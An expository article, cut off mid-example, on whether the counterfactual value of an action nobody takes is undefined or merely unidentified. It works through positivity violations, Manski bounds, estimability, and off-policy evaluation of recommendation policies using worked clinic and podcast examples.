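# Unidentified or undefined? The counterfactual value of actions that are not taken

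## What separates a value nobody can learn from a value that does not exist?

A counterfactual value is the outcome, or the expected outcome, that would follow if someone took a given action, whether or not anyone takes it. Doctors need such values to compare treatments, and some theories of rational choice rank actions by them. When nobody took the action, its value can be unidentified, meaning that it exists but nobody can learn it, or undefined, meaning that it does not exist. The two are easy to confuse because either way the person asking has no number.

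Suppose a sealed box holds some coins and nobody may open it. The coins add up to a definite amount, say $4.35, even if nobody knows what it is, and weighing the box might help someone estimate it. "The largest whole number" is different. It refers to nothing, because every whole number has a larger successor. Even a person who knew everything about whole numbers could not find it and would have to ask a different question.

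The sum in the box is unidentified, and the largest whole number is ill-defined. Which label fits an action that nobody takes is not always obvious. Two cases are hard to label. In one, no patient in the data received a particular treatment (a positivity violation). In the other, an agent can prove from its own program that it will not choose a particular option (the five-and-ten problem).

Treating a question as a function makes the contrast exact. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, define a causal question as a function Q that takes a fully specified model M, one with no free parameters, and returns a value Q(M). Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, split the requirement of being a function into two conditions: every input has at least one output, and no input has more than one. Their example of a relation that breaks the second condition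 is "divides". Since 3 divides both 3 and 6, "the number that 3 divides" has no single answer.

A question is well defined if it has exactly one answer once the situation is fully specified, regardless of what data are available. If it still has no answer or more than one, it is ill-defined.

They do come into the definition of identifiability. Each model M implies a probability distribution P(M) over whatever people can observe. Maclaren and Nicholson quote the standard definition, from the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim: given a set of assumptions, Q is identifiable if, for any two models that satisfy them,

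P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂).

*Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) describes identifiability by grouping the admissible models into classes, one for each distribution of the data. A question is identifiable if all the models within each class give the same answer, and two models in one class that give different answers show that it is not. Since P(M) is the whole distribution, not a sample from it, a larger study of the same kind would not show which answer is right.

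Basse and Bojinov give an example of such a pair of models, using a yes-or-no survey that some people do not answer. The data determine the share who respond and the share of "yes" among them, but not the share of "yes" among the people who do not respond. That last share is 0 in one model and 1 in the other, and both models imply the same data, so it is unidentified. It is still well defined, because each model contains exactly one value for it.

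The identification region is the set of answers that fit the data. If 80 percent of people respond and 60 percent of those say yes, the overall share of "yes" is between 48 and 68 percent. The share is a single number within any one model, and the range comes from comparing different models. A question is ill-defined through having several answers only if it has them all within one model. The two kinds of failure are easiest to mix up here because the range can look like many answers to one question.

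Assumptions narrow the region by ruling out models. For example, if we assume that the people who didn't respond would have answered as the others did, the overall share is 60 percent. An assumption can also rule out every model in which a question has no answer. But if one of those models describes the real situation, the question still has no answer.

### Interventions and potential outcomes

Two formalisms provide models for questions about actions. The first starts from potential outcomes, where Y(a) is the outcome that a unit, such as a patient, would have under action a. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) presents such a model as a list of units and functions that assign each unit exactly one value for each potential outcome in the model. A potential outcome therefore has a value by stipulation.

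The second formalism derives potential outcomes from a structural causal model. The model contains background variables with a probability distribution, and one equation for each remaining variable specifying how other variables produce it. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations alone. The potential outcome is the value of Y in the solution to the altered equations. Ibeling and Icard require this solution to be unique.

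A small model shows the procedure. Let A stand for taking a drug (1 for yes, 0 for no) and Y for hours of pain relief, and let U be individual variation that averages zero:

A := 0  
Y := 3 + 2A + U

Taking the drug has probability zero in this model, but the equations still determine its value. Replacing the first equation with A := 1 gives Y = 5 + U, so E[Y(1)], the expected outcome under the drug, is 5. A researcher who saw only the data could not have found this number. *Causal invariance and identifiability for interventions in multi-state models* (2026) states the general rule that one usually cannot infer the effect of a treatment nobody receives. This rule concerns inference, so it does not imply that the effect is undefined.

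### Conditioning on something that never happens

There is another expression that people often read as "the value of taking the drug", and it behaves quite differently. The conditional expectation E[Y | A = a] is the average outcome among the cases in which A in fact equals a. For an action with positive probability,

E[Y | A = a] = E[Y · 1(A = a)] / P(A = a),

where 1(A = a) equals 1 in those cases and 0 in all others. If P(A = a) = 0, the numerator is zero as well, and the formula gives 0/0.

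The rule relating conditional and joint probabilities does not determine a value for 0/0, as Myrvold (2014) explains in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*. Under this rule, a conditional probability multiplied by the probability of its condition must equal the probability that both things happen. When the condition has probability zero, the rule requires only that some number times zero equal zero, which is true of every number. The conditional probability is therefore usually left undefined, and the same difficulty arises for expectations.

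Attempts to fill the gap by taking limits can give conflicting answers. Myrvold discusses the probability that a point chosen uniformly at random on a perfect sphere is nearer to the equator than to a pole, given that it lies on the great circle through Greenwich and the poles. Half the circle's length is nearer to the equator, which suggests 1/2. But about 71 percent of the sphere's surface is nearer to the equator, and if the circle is treated as one of many equivalent meridians, the answer is 0.71. Both procedures are consistent with the same uniform distribution, so the distribution alone does not determine the probability.

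Hájek (2003) disputes that such quantities are undefined, arguing in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that the ratio is a poor analysis of a concept people already had. Someone who learns that a die landed odd gives probability zero to the claim that it landed even. Yet the probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, is surely 1. Hájek concludes that conditional probability should be the basic notion and that ordinary probability should be derived from it.

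The die example seems right, but its answer follows from logic alone, and we cannot deduce by logic alone how patients would fare under a drug that none of them takes. Hájek also gives examples that rest on independence (a coin's chance of heads, given some unrelated event of probability zero, is 1/2), where the answer comes from a judgment about how the coin works. So even if one agrees with Hájek that E[Y | A = a] can have a value when P(A = a) = 0, that value must come from something other than the distribution of the data.

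None of this affects E[Y(a)]. In the drug model, E[Y | A = 1] is 0/0 while E[Y(1)] is 5, so they are different quantities. *Causal inference via implied interventions* (2025) makes the same distinction in a more general setting. The conditional expectation is undefined wherever the action has zero density, while the causal mean comes from replacing the mechanism that produces the action.

The two expressions are often equal, which is probably why people confuse them. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, set out one group of assumptions under which the data yield E[Y(a)]:

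- People who take action a have the outcome Y(a).
- Among people with the same relevant characteristics, who takes the action is unrelated to their potential outcomes.
- The action has positive probability in every such group.

Under these assumptions, averaging the conditional expectations over the groups gives E[Y(a)]. This theorem gives conditions under which the two quantities are equal, but it does not define either of them. If the third assumption fails for a group, that group's conditional expectation is undefined and the derivation fails, but the potential outcome on the other side of the equation may still be well defined.

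### No value, every value, several values

Ill-definedness comes in different forms, and they call for different repairs.

Sometimes a value does not exist, as with the ratio 0/0, and this can also happen in a causal model. Suppose a lamp is lit exactly when its switch is on and a sensor reads "dark", and the sensor reads "light" when the lamp is lit and "dark" otherwise. With the switch off, the equations have one solution: the lamp is off and the sensor reads "dark". If we intervene to turn the switch on, the lamp must be lit if and only if it is not lit, so the equations have no solution. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) shows more generally that a model with feedback can have a unique solution and lose it after an intervention. Models without feedback loops always have exactly one solution, which is why the drug example did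 not have this problem. A real lamp of this kind would presumably flicker, and a model that includes time could represent that, but it would answer a question about the lamp at a given moment rather than the original question.

Sometimes every value qualifies. In formal logic, the material conditional "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. For a patient who does not take a drug, the material conditional "if the patient takes the drug, relief lasts x hours" is therefore true for x = 5, x = 0 and x = 1,000. Each of these conditionals is vacuously true, but together they are useless for choosing because they attach every possible result to the same action. The zero denominator belongs partly to this form and partly to the previous one, because the ratio has no value but the multiplication rule behind it permits every value.

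A description can also be ambiguous between a few values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) discusses the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had been in charge during the Korean War. The atom bomb sounds right in a conversation about his brutality, and catapults sound right in one about the weapons he knew. More facts about Caesar or Korea would not settle the answer. Most theorists think that context determines which possibilities count, so saying what to hold fixed can repair the question. Feedback can also produce several values. If the lamp lights when the switch is on and the sensor reads "light", turning the switch on leaves two solutions, one with the lamp lit and one with it off.

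### From defined to estimable

A well-defined and identifiable quantity may still be out of practical reach. It is estimable if one can approximate it reliably from a finite sample. Maclaren and Nicholson borrow three conditions from the mathematics of inverse problems, the problems in which one reasons back from effects to causes: a solution exists, it is unique, and it is stable, meaning that a small change in the data distribution produces only a small change in the answer. Identifiability gives uniqueness alone. ("Existence" here means that some model fits the data, which is a different matter from a question having an answer within a model.)

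The average payout of a gambling machine can fail at each stage.

For each whole number k from 1 upward, a machine pays the player $2ᵏ with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ and takes $2ᵏ with the same probability. These rules fully specify the game, but the player's average result is undefined because it would equal infinity minus infinity. Each possible win adds 50 cents to the expected winnings, and there are infinitely many possible wins, so the expected winnings are infinite. The expected losses are infinite for the same reason.

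**A value can be defined but not identifiable.** Another machine has a largest prize, so its average exists, but its log records any prize over $100 only as "over $100". A machine with a top prize of $200 and one with a top prize of $900 can produce identical logs forever.

A value can be **identifiable but not estimable**. Suppose the log shows every payout exactly, on a machine whose top prize is finite but has no known limit. The full distribution of payouts determines the average. But replacing a payout of nothing with a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million raises that average by a dollar, and 10,000 plays would miss the prize about 99 times in 100. A rarer and larger prize could go unseen in the same way over any number of plays, so no number is enough to estimate the average reliably. Maclaren and Nicholson trace this impossibility to a 1956 result by the statisticians Raghu Raj Bahadur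 and Leonard Savage. *Ill-posed inverse problems in economics* (Horowitz, 2013) describes the same problem in econometrics, where the mapping from data to answer can exist but be discontinuous.

The quantity one wants to learn has to be defined before anyone can ask whether it is identifiable. Basse and Bojinov build this order into their framework by requiring that quantity to be a function. Applied guidance follows the same order. *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe* has analysts state the estimand, the quantity they set out to learn, before they consider whether the data can provide it.

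### The two-part test

These definitions give a test for the value of any untaken action. If a completely specified model gives no number for the value, or more than one, the value is ill-defined and the test ends there. If the model gives exactly one number, but another model with the same assumptions and the same distribution of data gives a different number, the value is unidentified.

The coins pass the first part because a complete list of the box's contents has one sum, but they fail the second because a different list could fit everything people can observe from outside. "The largest whole number" fails the first part, so the second part has no values to compare.

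Showing that a value fails the second part is easier than showing that it passes. One pair of models that share the data distribution but give different answers is enough to show failure, whereas not having found such a pair proves very little. Basse and Bojinov give the usual way to show that a value passes, which is to write the answer as a function of the data distribution alone. Any two models that share the distribution must then give the same answer.

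## If an action is never taken in the data, is its value undefined or only unidentified?

Usually the value is only unidentified. When an action has probability zero in some group, researchers can't use the standard formula to compute its value from data, which can make the value seem undefined. The derivation of the formula shows where it fails.

### The step that needs positivity

The adjustment formula, also called the g-formula, expresses E[Y(a)], the expected outcome if everyone took action a, in terms of quantities researchers can observe. Let A be the action a person took, Y the recorded outcome, and Z the characteristics that could influence both. The formula holds under three assumptions: consistency (Y = Y(a) for anyone with A = a), exchangeability (among people with the same Z, A is independent of Y(a)) and positivity (P(A = a | Z = z) > 0 for every z with P(Z = z) > 0).

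The derivation begins by dividing the population into groups:

E[Y(a)] = Σ_z E[Y(a) | Z = z] P(Z = z)

This line needs none of the three assumptions. An overall average is always the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. The next line replaces each whole group with those of its members who took the action:

= Σ_z E[Y(a) | A = a, Z = z] P(Z = z)

Exchangeability makes these members representative of their group, and positivity ensures that there are some. Consistency then allows the recorded outcome to stand in for the potential outcome:

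= Σ_z E[Y | A = a, Z = z] P(Z = z)

Now suppose that a group, z*, has positive probability in the population but nobody in it ever takes the action. This is a population violation of positivity. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) explains that the term E[Y(a) | A = a, Z = z*] is then undefined and the second equality fails. The line before that equality instead uses E[Y(a) | Z = z*], the average over the whole group. Each member of the group has a potential outcome, so this average is defined, and so is E[Y(a)].

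An equivalent version of the formula, which weights each recorded outcome by 1/P(A = a | Z), also fails because it requires dividing by zero in group z*. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, likewise state that the formula is not defined under a population violation. They still calculate bounds on the treatment effect, which would make no sense if the effect had no value.

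The word "ill-defined" does appear in this literature, and it can mislead. Chatton and colleagues trace population violations to an "ill-defined target population", for example when a study has failed to exclude people who should not be in it. Their complaint is that the researchers chose the wrong people to average over. The average over those people may still have exactly one value. (People who could not receive the treatment at all raise a further problem, because it may be unclear what their potential outcome would be.)

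### A clinic that treats every severe patient

Suppose 40 percent of a clinic's patients are severely ill and its doctors treat all of them. The other 60 percent are mildly ill, and the doctors treat half of them. Of the untreated mild patients, 70 percent recover. What share of all patients would recover if the clinic treated nobody?

Let t be the share of severe patients who would recover without treatment. If exchangeability holds among the mild patients, the answer is

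E[Y(0)] = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4t = 0.42 + 0.4t.

The clinic never leaves a severe patient untreated, so its records contain no information about t. Like the share of "yes" among people who do not answer a survey, t has one value in each model, but the records are consistent with any value from 0 to 1. The untreated recovery rate is therefore well defined but unidentified, and it lies between 42 and 82 percent.

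Exchangeability does not help with the severe patients. It holds trivially among them, because an action that never varies is independent of everything. A researcher could measure every characteristic that affects recovery and still learn nothing about t.

Worst-case bounds like the range from 42 to 82 percent are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the idea to the statistician William Cochran, who used it for missing survey data in 1953 and abandoned it because the results were often too conservative to be useful. Manski applied it to causal questions in 1990.

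Manski's original version does not assume exchangeability. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) sets out the derivation, which divides people by the treatment they received:

E[Y(a)] = E[Y(a) | A = a] P(A = a) + E[Y(a) | A ≠ a] P(A ≠ a)

We can learn everything on the right-hand side from data except E[Y(a) | A ≠ a], the average outcome that people who took other actions would have had under action a. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so does this average. Substituting 0 and 1 for it gives lower and upper bounds on E[Y(a)] that differ by P(A ≠ a), the share of people whose outcome under a is counterfactual.

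In the clinic, 30 percent of patients are mild and untreated, and 70 percent of them recover, which contributes 21 percentage points to the overall untreated recovery rate. The other patients all received treatment, so without exchangeability the overall untreated rate could be anywhere from 21 to 91 percent. Under exchangeability, the treated mild patients would also have recovered at a rate of 70 percent without treatment, so only the severe group's untreated rate remains unknown.

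Further assumptions can narrow the range. Suppose that 80 percent of treated mild patients recover and 50 percent of treated severe patients do.

| Assumption added | Untreated recovery rate |
|---|---|
| None, except that each patient either recovers or does not | 21% to 91% |
| Exchangeability among mild patients | 42% to 82% |
| Treatment never prevents a recovery | 42% to 62% |
| Treatment raises recovery by the same number of points in both groups | 58% |

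If treatment never prevents a recovery, t cannot exceed the 50 percent that severe patients achieve with treatment. If treatment adds ten points among severe patients, as it does among mild ones, then t is exactly 40 percent. But the records can't be used to test that last assumption for severe patients.

Worst-case bounds also require limits on the outcome. Recovery is either 0 or 1, but the cost of later care has no obvious maximum. If the severe patients' untreated costs could be arbitrarily high, the average would have no upper bound.

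Whether bounds are useful depends mainly on how large the unobserved group is. Under Manski's original assumptions, bounds on a treatment effect always include zero, so they can never show that a treatment works. Susmann and colleagues keep exchangeability and drop only positivity, so their bounds can exclude zero. In the clinic, 68 percent of patients would recover if everyone received treatment, and the effect of treating everyone rather than nobody lies between −14 and +26 percentage points, a range that includes zero. But if severe patients made up only 10 percent of the clinic and the other rates stayed the same, the effect would lie between +4 and +14 points. A researcher could then conclude that treatment helps on average without seeing any untreated severe patients.

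### Two models that agree on all the data

The clinic's missing value is easy to spot because one of the actions never occurs in a whole group. Positivity can also fail when each action is common on its own but a combination of them never occurs. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) constructs two models in which this happens.

Both models contain two actions, X₁ and X₂, and two outcomes, Y₁ and Y₂, and each of these variables is 0 or 1. A hidden fair coin sets both actions to the same value, so X₁ = 0 together with X₂ = 1 never occurs. A separate hidden coin, U₂, influences both outcomes. The models differ in which action matters:

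- In model 1, Y₁ matches U₂ with probability 1/3, whatever X₁ is. Y₂ matches U₂ with probability 1/3 if X₂ = 0 and 2/3 if X₂ = 1.
- In model 2, Y₂ matches U₂ with probability 2/3, whatever X₂ is. Y₁ matches U₂ with probability 2/3 if X₁ = 0 and 1/3 if X₁ = 1.

When both actions are 0, the two outcomes have the same chance of matching U₂, so they are slightly more likely to agree than disagree. When both actions are 1, one outcome matches U₂ with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3, so they are slightly more likely to disagree. X₂ causes this change in model 1, and X₁ causes it in model 2. Observers cannot tell which action is responsible because the two actions always have the same value.

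An intervention that sets X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1 would distinguish the two models. In model 1, if U₂ = 0, both outcomes are 0 only when both match U₂, which has probability (1/3)(2/3) = 2/9. If U₂ = 1, both outcomes are 0 only when neither matches U₂, which has probability (2/3)(1/3) = 2/9, so the average is also 2/9. In model 2, the corresponding probabilities are (2/3)(2/3) = 4/9 and (1/3)(1/3) = 1/9, which average to 5/18.

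| Situation | P(Y₁ = 0, Y₂ = 0) in model 1 | P(Y₁ = 0, Y₂ = 0) in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both actions observed at 0 | 5/18 | 5/18 |
| Both actions observed at 1 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| do(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1) | 2/9 | 5/18 |

Kivva and colleagues print 4/9 and 5/9 as the probabilities that both outcomes are 0 under the intervention, but these are the probabilities that the two outcomes are equal. The correct values are half as large, 2/9 and 5/18. This doesn't affect their argument, because the models still give different probabilities under the intervention while matching on everything observable.

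Exchangeability holds in this example because the coin that sets the actions has no influence on the outcomes. The only problem is the missing combination. The pair of models proves that the effect is unidentified, but each model gives exactly one probability for the intervention, so the pair gives no reason to think the effect is undefined.

The example matters because standard software can miss the problem. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for turning a question about an intervention into a formula about observable data, given a graph of which variables influence which. Algorithms based on it examine only the graph. For this graph they report that the effect is identifiable and return

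P(y₁ | x₁, x₂) P(y₂ | y₁, x₁, x₂).

With x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, both factors condition on something that never happens. The rules are correct under their assumptions, which include positivity, but the graph doesn't show whether positivity holds. Kivva and colleagues therefore include it in the definition of identifiability and consider only models in which every combination of observed values has positive probability. This makes the algorithm's result correct by excluding both models in the example, so it doesn't help someone who faces a missing combination in practice learn what that combination would do.

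### When weaker conditions are enough

Strict positivity, the condition that every combination of observed values has positive probability, is stronger than necessary for many questions because it covers outcomes as well as actions. If no untreated mild patient suffers a certain complication, strict positivity fails, but the adjustment formula still works, with the complication's probability equal to zero for these patients.

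Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, give the example of a graph in which Z influences both X and Y, and X influences Y. Strict positivity is enough to identify the effect of X on Y, but so is the weaker condition P(X | Z) > 0. They suggest that researchers sometimes assume the stronger condition only because it is technically convenient. Kivva and colleagues report that Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl similarly relaxed the condition in 2006, requiring only that the actions have positive probability given their observed causes. Hwang, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference*, compare several ways to derive from a causal graph a positivity condition that makes a given identification formula valid.

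A question about one action can need less still. The clinic's recovery rate under universal treatment requires treated patients in both groups and no untreated ones, so the records identify it at 68 percent. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, give the example of a rule that assigns 5 grams of a drug to women and 3 grams to men. Evaluating it requires positivity for 5 grams among women and for 3 grams among men. Whether any man ever took 5 grams is irrelevant. (Estimates of a decision rule's value from logged decisions depend on the same fact.)

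The condition can be weakened only up to a point. Chen and Darwiche prove that the graph and the data cannot identify an action's effect if the assumptions allow some value of the action to have probability zero and the action can affect the outcome by a route that does not pass through another of the actions in question. The result covers nearly every case of interest, since people rarely ask about the effect of an action that cannot influence the outcome. Identifying the effect in these cases requires knowledge beyond the graph and the data.

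One kind that Chen and Darwiche study is a functional dependency, where a variable's causes determine it completely. A country, for instance, determines its own minimum driving age. Suppose a researcher wants the effect of car ownership on injuries, the driving age influences both, and the data record each person's country but not the driving age. Ordinarily a hidden common cause like this could make the effect unidentifiable. Here the researcher can compare owners with non-owners within each country, which holds the driving age constant without anyone having to know what it is. In the notation of Chen and Darwiche's own example, where A determines the hidden variable, the effect is

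P(y | do(x)) = Σₐ P(a) P(y | a, x).

This deals with the hidden variable but not with missing actions. The formula still requires both car owners and non-owners in every country, so it would fail in the same way as the clinic's formula if one country had no car owners.

A dependency that determines the action itself is a worse problem because it contradicts positivity. Suppose a second clinic treats severe patients and nobody else, so that severity determines treatment. Chen and Darwiche observe that when assumptions conflict like this, no model satisfies all of them, and the effect is then "not well defined" and also "trivially identifiable". It is identifiable only because there are no models that could give different values for it. Researchers who assumed positivity for the second clinic would get a formula that describes no possible clinic. Without that false assumption, some models fit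 the clinic, and each contains an untreated recovery rate that the clinic's records do not identify.

Probabilities of zero can occasionally help identify an effect. *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Chen and Darwiche) presents an effect that becomes identifiable partly because certain outcomes never occur in certain circumstances, so terms that researchers could not otherwise calculate are multiplied by zero. Researchers can observe that those outcomes never occur, but when an action has zero probability, they have no observations of its outcome.

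More detailed causal knowledge can sometimes replace those observations. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) deals with surgery and anesthesia, whose effects are hard to separate because patients who have one also have the other. It extends its method to a single group in which an action has probability zero, and shows that knowing the causal paths within that group can still identify the effect there. But identifying the average effect in the whole population requires finding every such group and solving the problem in each, which may be difficult when the groups depend on many characteristics.

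### Never in the population, or never in the sample

The discussion so far has assumed that the probabilities are known exactly, but researchers have only a sample. If nobody in a group took an action, the action may have probability zero in that group, which is a population violation, or it may be possible but happen not to appear in the data, which is a sample violation.

Zivich and colleagues give an example in which we cannot tell from the data whether the value of an action never taken is undefined or only unidentified. The example has 246 people in four groups, defined by two characteristics, V and W.

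| Group | Took the action | Did not take it | Had the outcome, among those who did not take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 1, W = 1 | 17 | 50 | 36% |
| V = 1, W = 0 | 38 | 26 | 42% |
| V = 0, W = 1 | 75 | 25 | 44% |
| V = 0, W = 0 | 15 | 0 | no data |

Zivich and colleagues describe two populations from which the sample could have come. In one, people with V = 0 and W = 0 always take the action, and in the other, 1 percent of them do not. Even in the second population, 15 people from this group would all take the action about 86 percent of the time, so a researcher should expect an empty cell in either case, although Zivich and colleagues call the second sample unlucky. A sample from the second population would need about 300 people from this group to have a 95 percent chance of including even one who did not take the action.

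According to Zivich and colleagues, a population violation is a problem of identifiability and a sample violation is a problem of estimability. The relation between them runs one way. If an action has probability zero in a group, it will be missing from every sample of that group, but an action can be missing from a sample when its probability is positive. (If the people in the data are themselves the whole population of interest, the distinction disappears.)

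The classification seems right about identifiability but needs some care about estimability. A violation in one sample does not by itself make a quantity inestimable, because estimability concerns what samples could achieve in general. In the population where 1 percent do not take the action, a larger study would eventually fill the empty cell, so the quantity is estimable and these 246 people are just too few. But if the groups depend on a continuous characteristic such as exact age, every finite sample leaves almost all of the possible groups empty, however many people it includes. Researchers then have to assume something about how outcomes or actions vary with age before they can estimate anything.

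The distinction matters most for the choice of remedy. Researchers facing a population violation can report bounds, exclude the affected group, or ask about a different action plan, and these remedies also work for a sample violation. The usual remedies for a sample violation, a larger sample and a statistical model, do not work for a population violation, because a larger sample will never contain an action that has probability zero.

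Modeling is the more dangerous remedy because a model can produce a number in both cases. Zivich and colleagues consider a logistic regression that treats V and W as having separate influences on the action. It gives the empty group a positive estimated probability of not taking the action, which removes the division by zero. The model may be a reasonable approximation if the true probability is 1 percent, but if it is zero, the model is wrong about exactly the group that caused the problem, and the error can't be seen in the output. More flexible methods have the same problem, and their settings can determine whether there is an estimate at all. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, requiring at least ten people in each final subgroup gives results close to the regression's, while requiring only five can bring back the division by zero.

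### Diagnosing a violation

Recent diagnostic work is better at finding where data are thin than at explaining why. A common check is to estimate each person's probability of taking the action and look for extreme values. Chatton and colleagues point out that these estimates can change considerably with the model used, and that the check identifies individuals but not what they have in common. Their alternative repeatedly splits the sample by people's characteristics and reports any subgroup above a minimum size in which the action is rarer than a chosen threshold.

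They applied the method to 6,224 university students in a study of whether childhood exposure to violence leads people to commit violence against partners. With a threshold of 0.7 percent and subgroups of more than 62 people, they found no violation for the exposure itself. They then asked what its effect would be if everyone were highly religious, which also requires highly religious students in every relevant subgroup. The method flagged 14 subgroups. One consisted of 57 students who had been exposed to violence and whose parents had particular levels of education. Only 2 percent of them were highly religious, just under the 2.1 percent threshold for that part of the sample.

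Chatton and colleagues decided that this was a matter of chance, since people can be very religious whatever their parents' education. That seems sensible, but the decision did not come from the algorithm. As they say, only knowledge of the subject can separate the two kinds of violation.

Ring and Schomaker focus on continuous treatments such as doses, where almost every exact value is missing from any sample. Their diagnostic measures how much data lies near each combination of treatment and characteristics that a particular question involves. To use it, researchers must decide what counts as near, and therefore how far they are willing to extrapolate.

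They also doubt that population violations are common. When a study concerns a treatment that its subjects could in principle receive, they argue, the probability of receiving it is rarely exactly zero. Doctors make mistakes and patients ignore instructions, so patients will occasionally receive even a forbidden treatment. On this view, most supposed population violations are extreme sample violations.

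Rare exceptions to a treatment rule may well occur in medicine, but they are of limited help. Suppose the first clinic failed to treat one severe patient in 10,000. Under exchangeability, the untreated recovery rate would then be identifiable, but researchers would need enormous records to estimate it. They would also have to believe that the rare untreated patients were typical of severe patients. People who refuse treatment, or whom a hospital overlooks, probably differ in ways that affect recovery, so the exceptions that restore positivity are likely to make exchangeability less believable. A computer program that follows a fixed rule may have no exceptions at all, because it can give an action a probability of exactly zero.

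An alternative is to use methods that do not depend on the diagnosis, since a region can contain no treated people even when everyone in it had some chance of treatment. In *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations*, Lee and Weidner (2021) simulate 100 people with a characteristic x between 0 and 1 and a probability of treatment equal to x⁴. Everyone with x above 0 has some chance of treatment, but nobody with x below 0.58 receives it. In another simulation, everyone has a 30 percent chance of treatment, but large regions still contain no treated people when people are grouped by two characteristics. Lee and Weidner's bounds are valid whether or not the true probability in such regions is zero. They combine information only among small sets of people with similar characteristics, so they are usually wider than a conventional estimate and narrower than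 Manski's original bounds.

In a related approach by Susmann and colleagues, researchers choose a cutoff and use worst-case values for every group whose probability of an action falls below it. A higher cutoff puts more people in the unknown part and widens the bounds, but it avoids relying on a few unusual cases. For the 246 people, using worst-case values for the empty group gives a rate of the outcome without the action between 39 and 45 percent, ignoring sampling error in the other three groups. That range is correct for both populations that Zivich and colleagues describe.

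## What can logged decisions say about a policy that takes unlogged actions?

Logged decisions show how much reward the policy would get from the actions that appear in the log. Without a further assumption, they give no information about the policy's other actions.

A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each context. The logging policy chose the recorded actions, and off-policy evaluation uses the resulting data to estimate the value of another policy, called the target policy. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the example of a streaming service that wants to evaluate a new recommendation system on past data before showing its recommendations to users.

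The value of a policy π is the average reward it would produce. If r(x, a) is the expected reward of action a in context x, then

V(π) = Σ_x P(x) Σ_a π(a | x) r(x, a).

The logging policy does not appear in this formula. The environment determines the contexts and rewards, so different records would not change the target policy's value. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) sets up the same problem with potential outcomes, giving each action a reward R(a) whether or not the logging policy chose it. The value therefore passes the first part of the two-part test if a fully specified model contains a reward for every action the target policy might take.

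Suppose the streaming service has two equally common contexts, morning and evening visits, and the target policy always recommends one podcast. In the morning, the logging policy recommended this podcast half the time, and 60 percent of the users who saw the recommendation played it. In the evening, the logging policy never recommended it. If t is the share of evening users who would have played the podcast if recommended, the target policy's value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5t = 0.3 + 0.5t.

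### An estimator that fills gaps with zero

The inverse-propensity estimator reweights the logged rewards so that each action counts as often as it would under the target policy. Its derivation multiplies and divides each term of V(π) by π₀(a | x), the logging policy's probability of the action:

V(π) = Σ_x P(x) Σ_a π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × r(x, a)

The right-hand side is now an average over decisions made by the logging policy, so a researcher can estimate it from n logged decisions:

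V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / π₀(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)] × Rᵢ

The derivation requires π₀(a | x) > 0 for every action that the target policy might take. If the logging policy never takes one of these actions, its ratio is undefined, although its expected reward is still defined. The estimator computes ratios only for actions in the log, so it omits the terms for unlogged actions without dividing by zero or giving a warning.

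In the podcast example, a quarter of all visits are morning visits on which the logging policy recommended the podcast. Each has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and their average reward is 0.6. Every other visit has a weight of zero. As the number of visits grows, the estimator converges to 0.25 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.3, whatever the value of t.

An estimate of 0.3 would be right if no evening user would play the podcast. It is cautious only because the service scores a failure to play as 0. Suppose the service instead scores a play as 0 and a failure to play as −1, which subtracts one from every reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The estimator now converges to 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2, or 0.8 on the original scale, which would be right if every evening user would play the podcast. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) found that policies trained with this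 estimator did much worse after the same shift in rewards.

The error can also lead a service to choose the wrong policy. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 0, and a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy takes unlogged actions 60 percent of the time and each earns −1, the estimator leaves out −0.6 of its value. Both policies then appear to be worth −0.1, even with unlimited data.

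The average weight in the log can be used to detect the problem. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that its expected value equals one minus the probability that the target policy takes an unlogged action. In the podcast log the average weight is 0.5, so half of the target policy's decisions have no counterpart in the data. This check does not narrow the range of t, which could still be anything from 0 to 1.

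A low variance, however, does not mean the estimate is reliable. Douglas and colleagues point out that if the log contains only actions the target policy would never take, the estimate is always zero and so has no variance.

### Two games with identical logs

In *Rank Without an Oracle*, Wang, Cao and Tang (2026) prove that sometimes no method can recover the missing part from the log alone. Their proof uses two games that produce the same data.

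Three players each choose 0 or 1. In the log, player 1 always chooses 0, while players 2 and 3 choose 1 with probabilities 0.25 and 0.5. Player 1's expected payoff depends on the choices a₁ and a₂ of the first two players:

- Game 1: 0.4 + 0.1a₁
- Game 2: 0.4 + 0.1a₁ + 0.2a₁a₂

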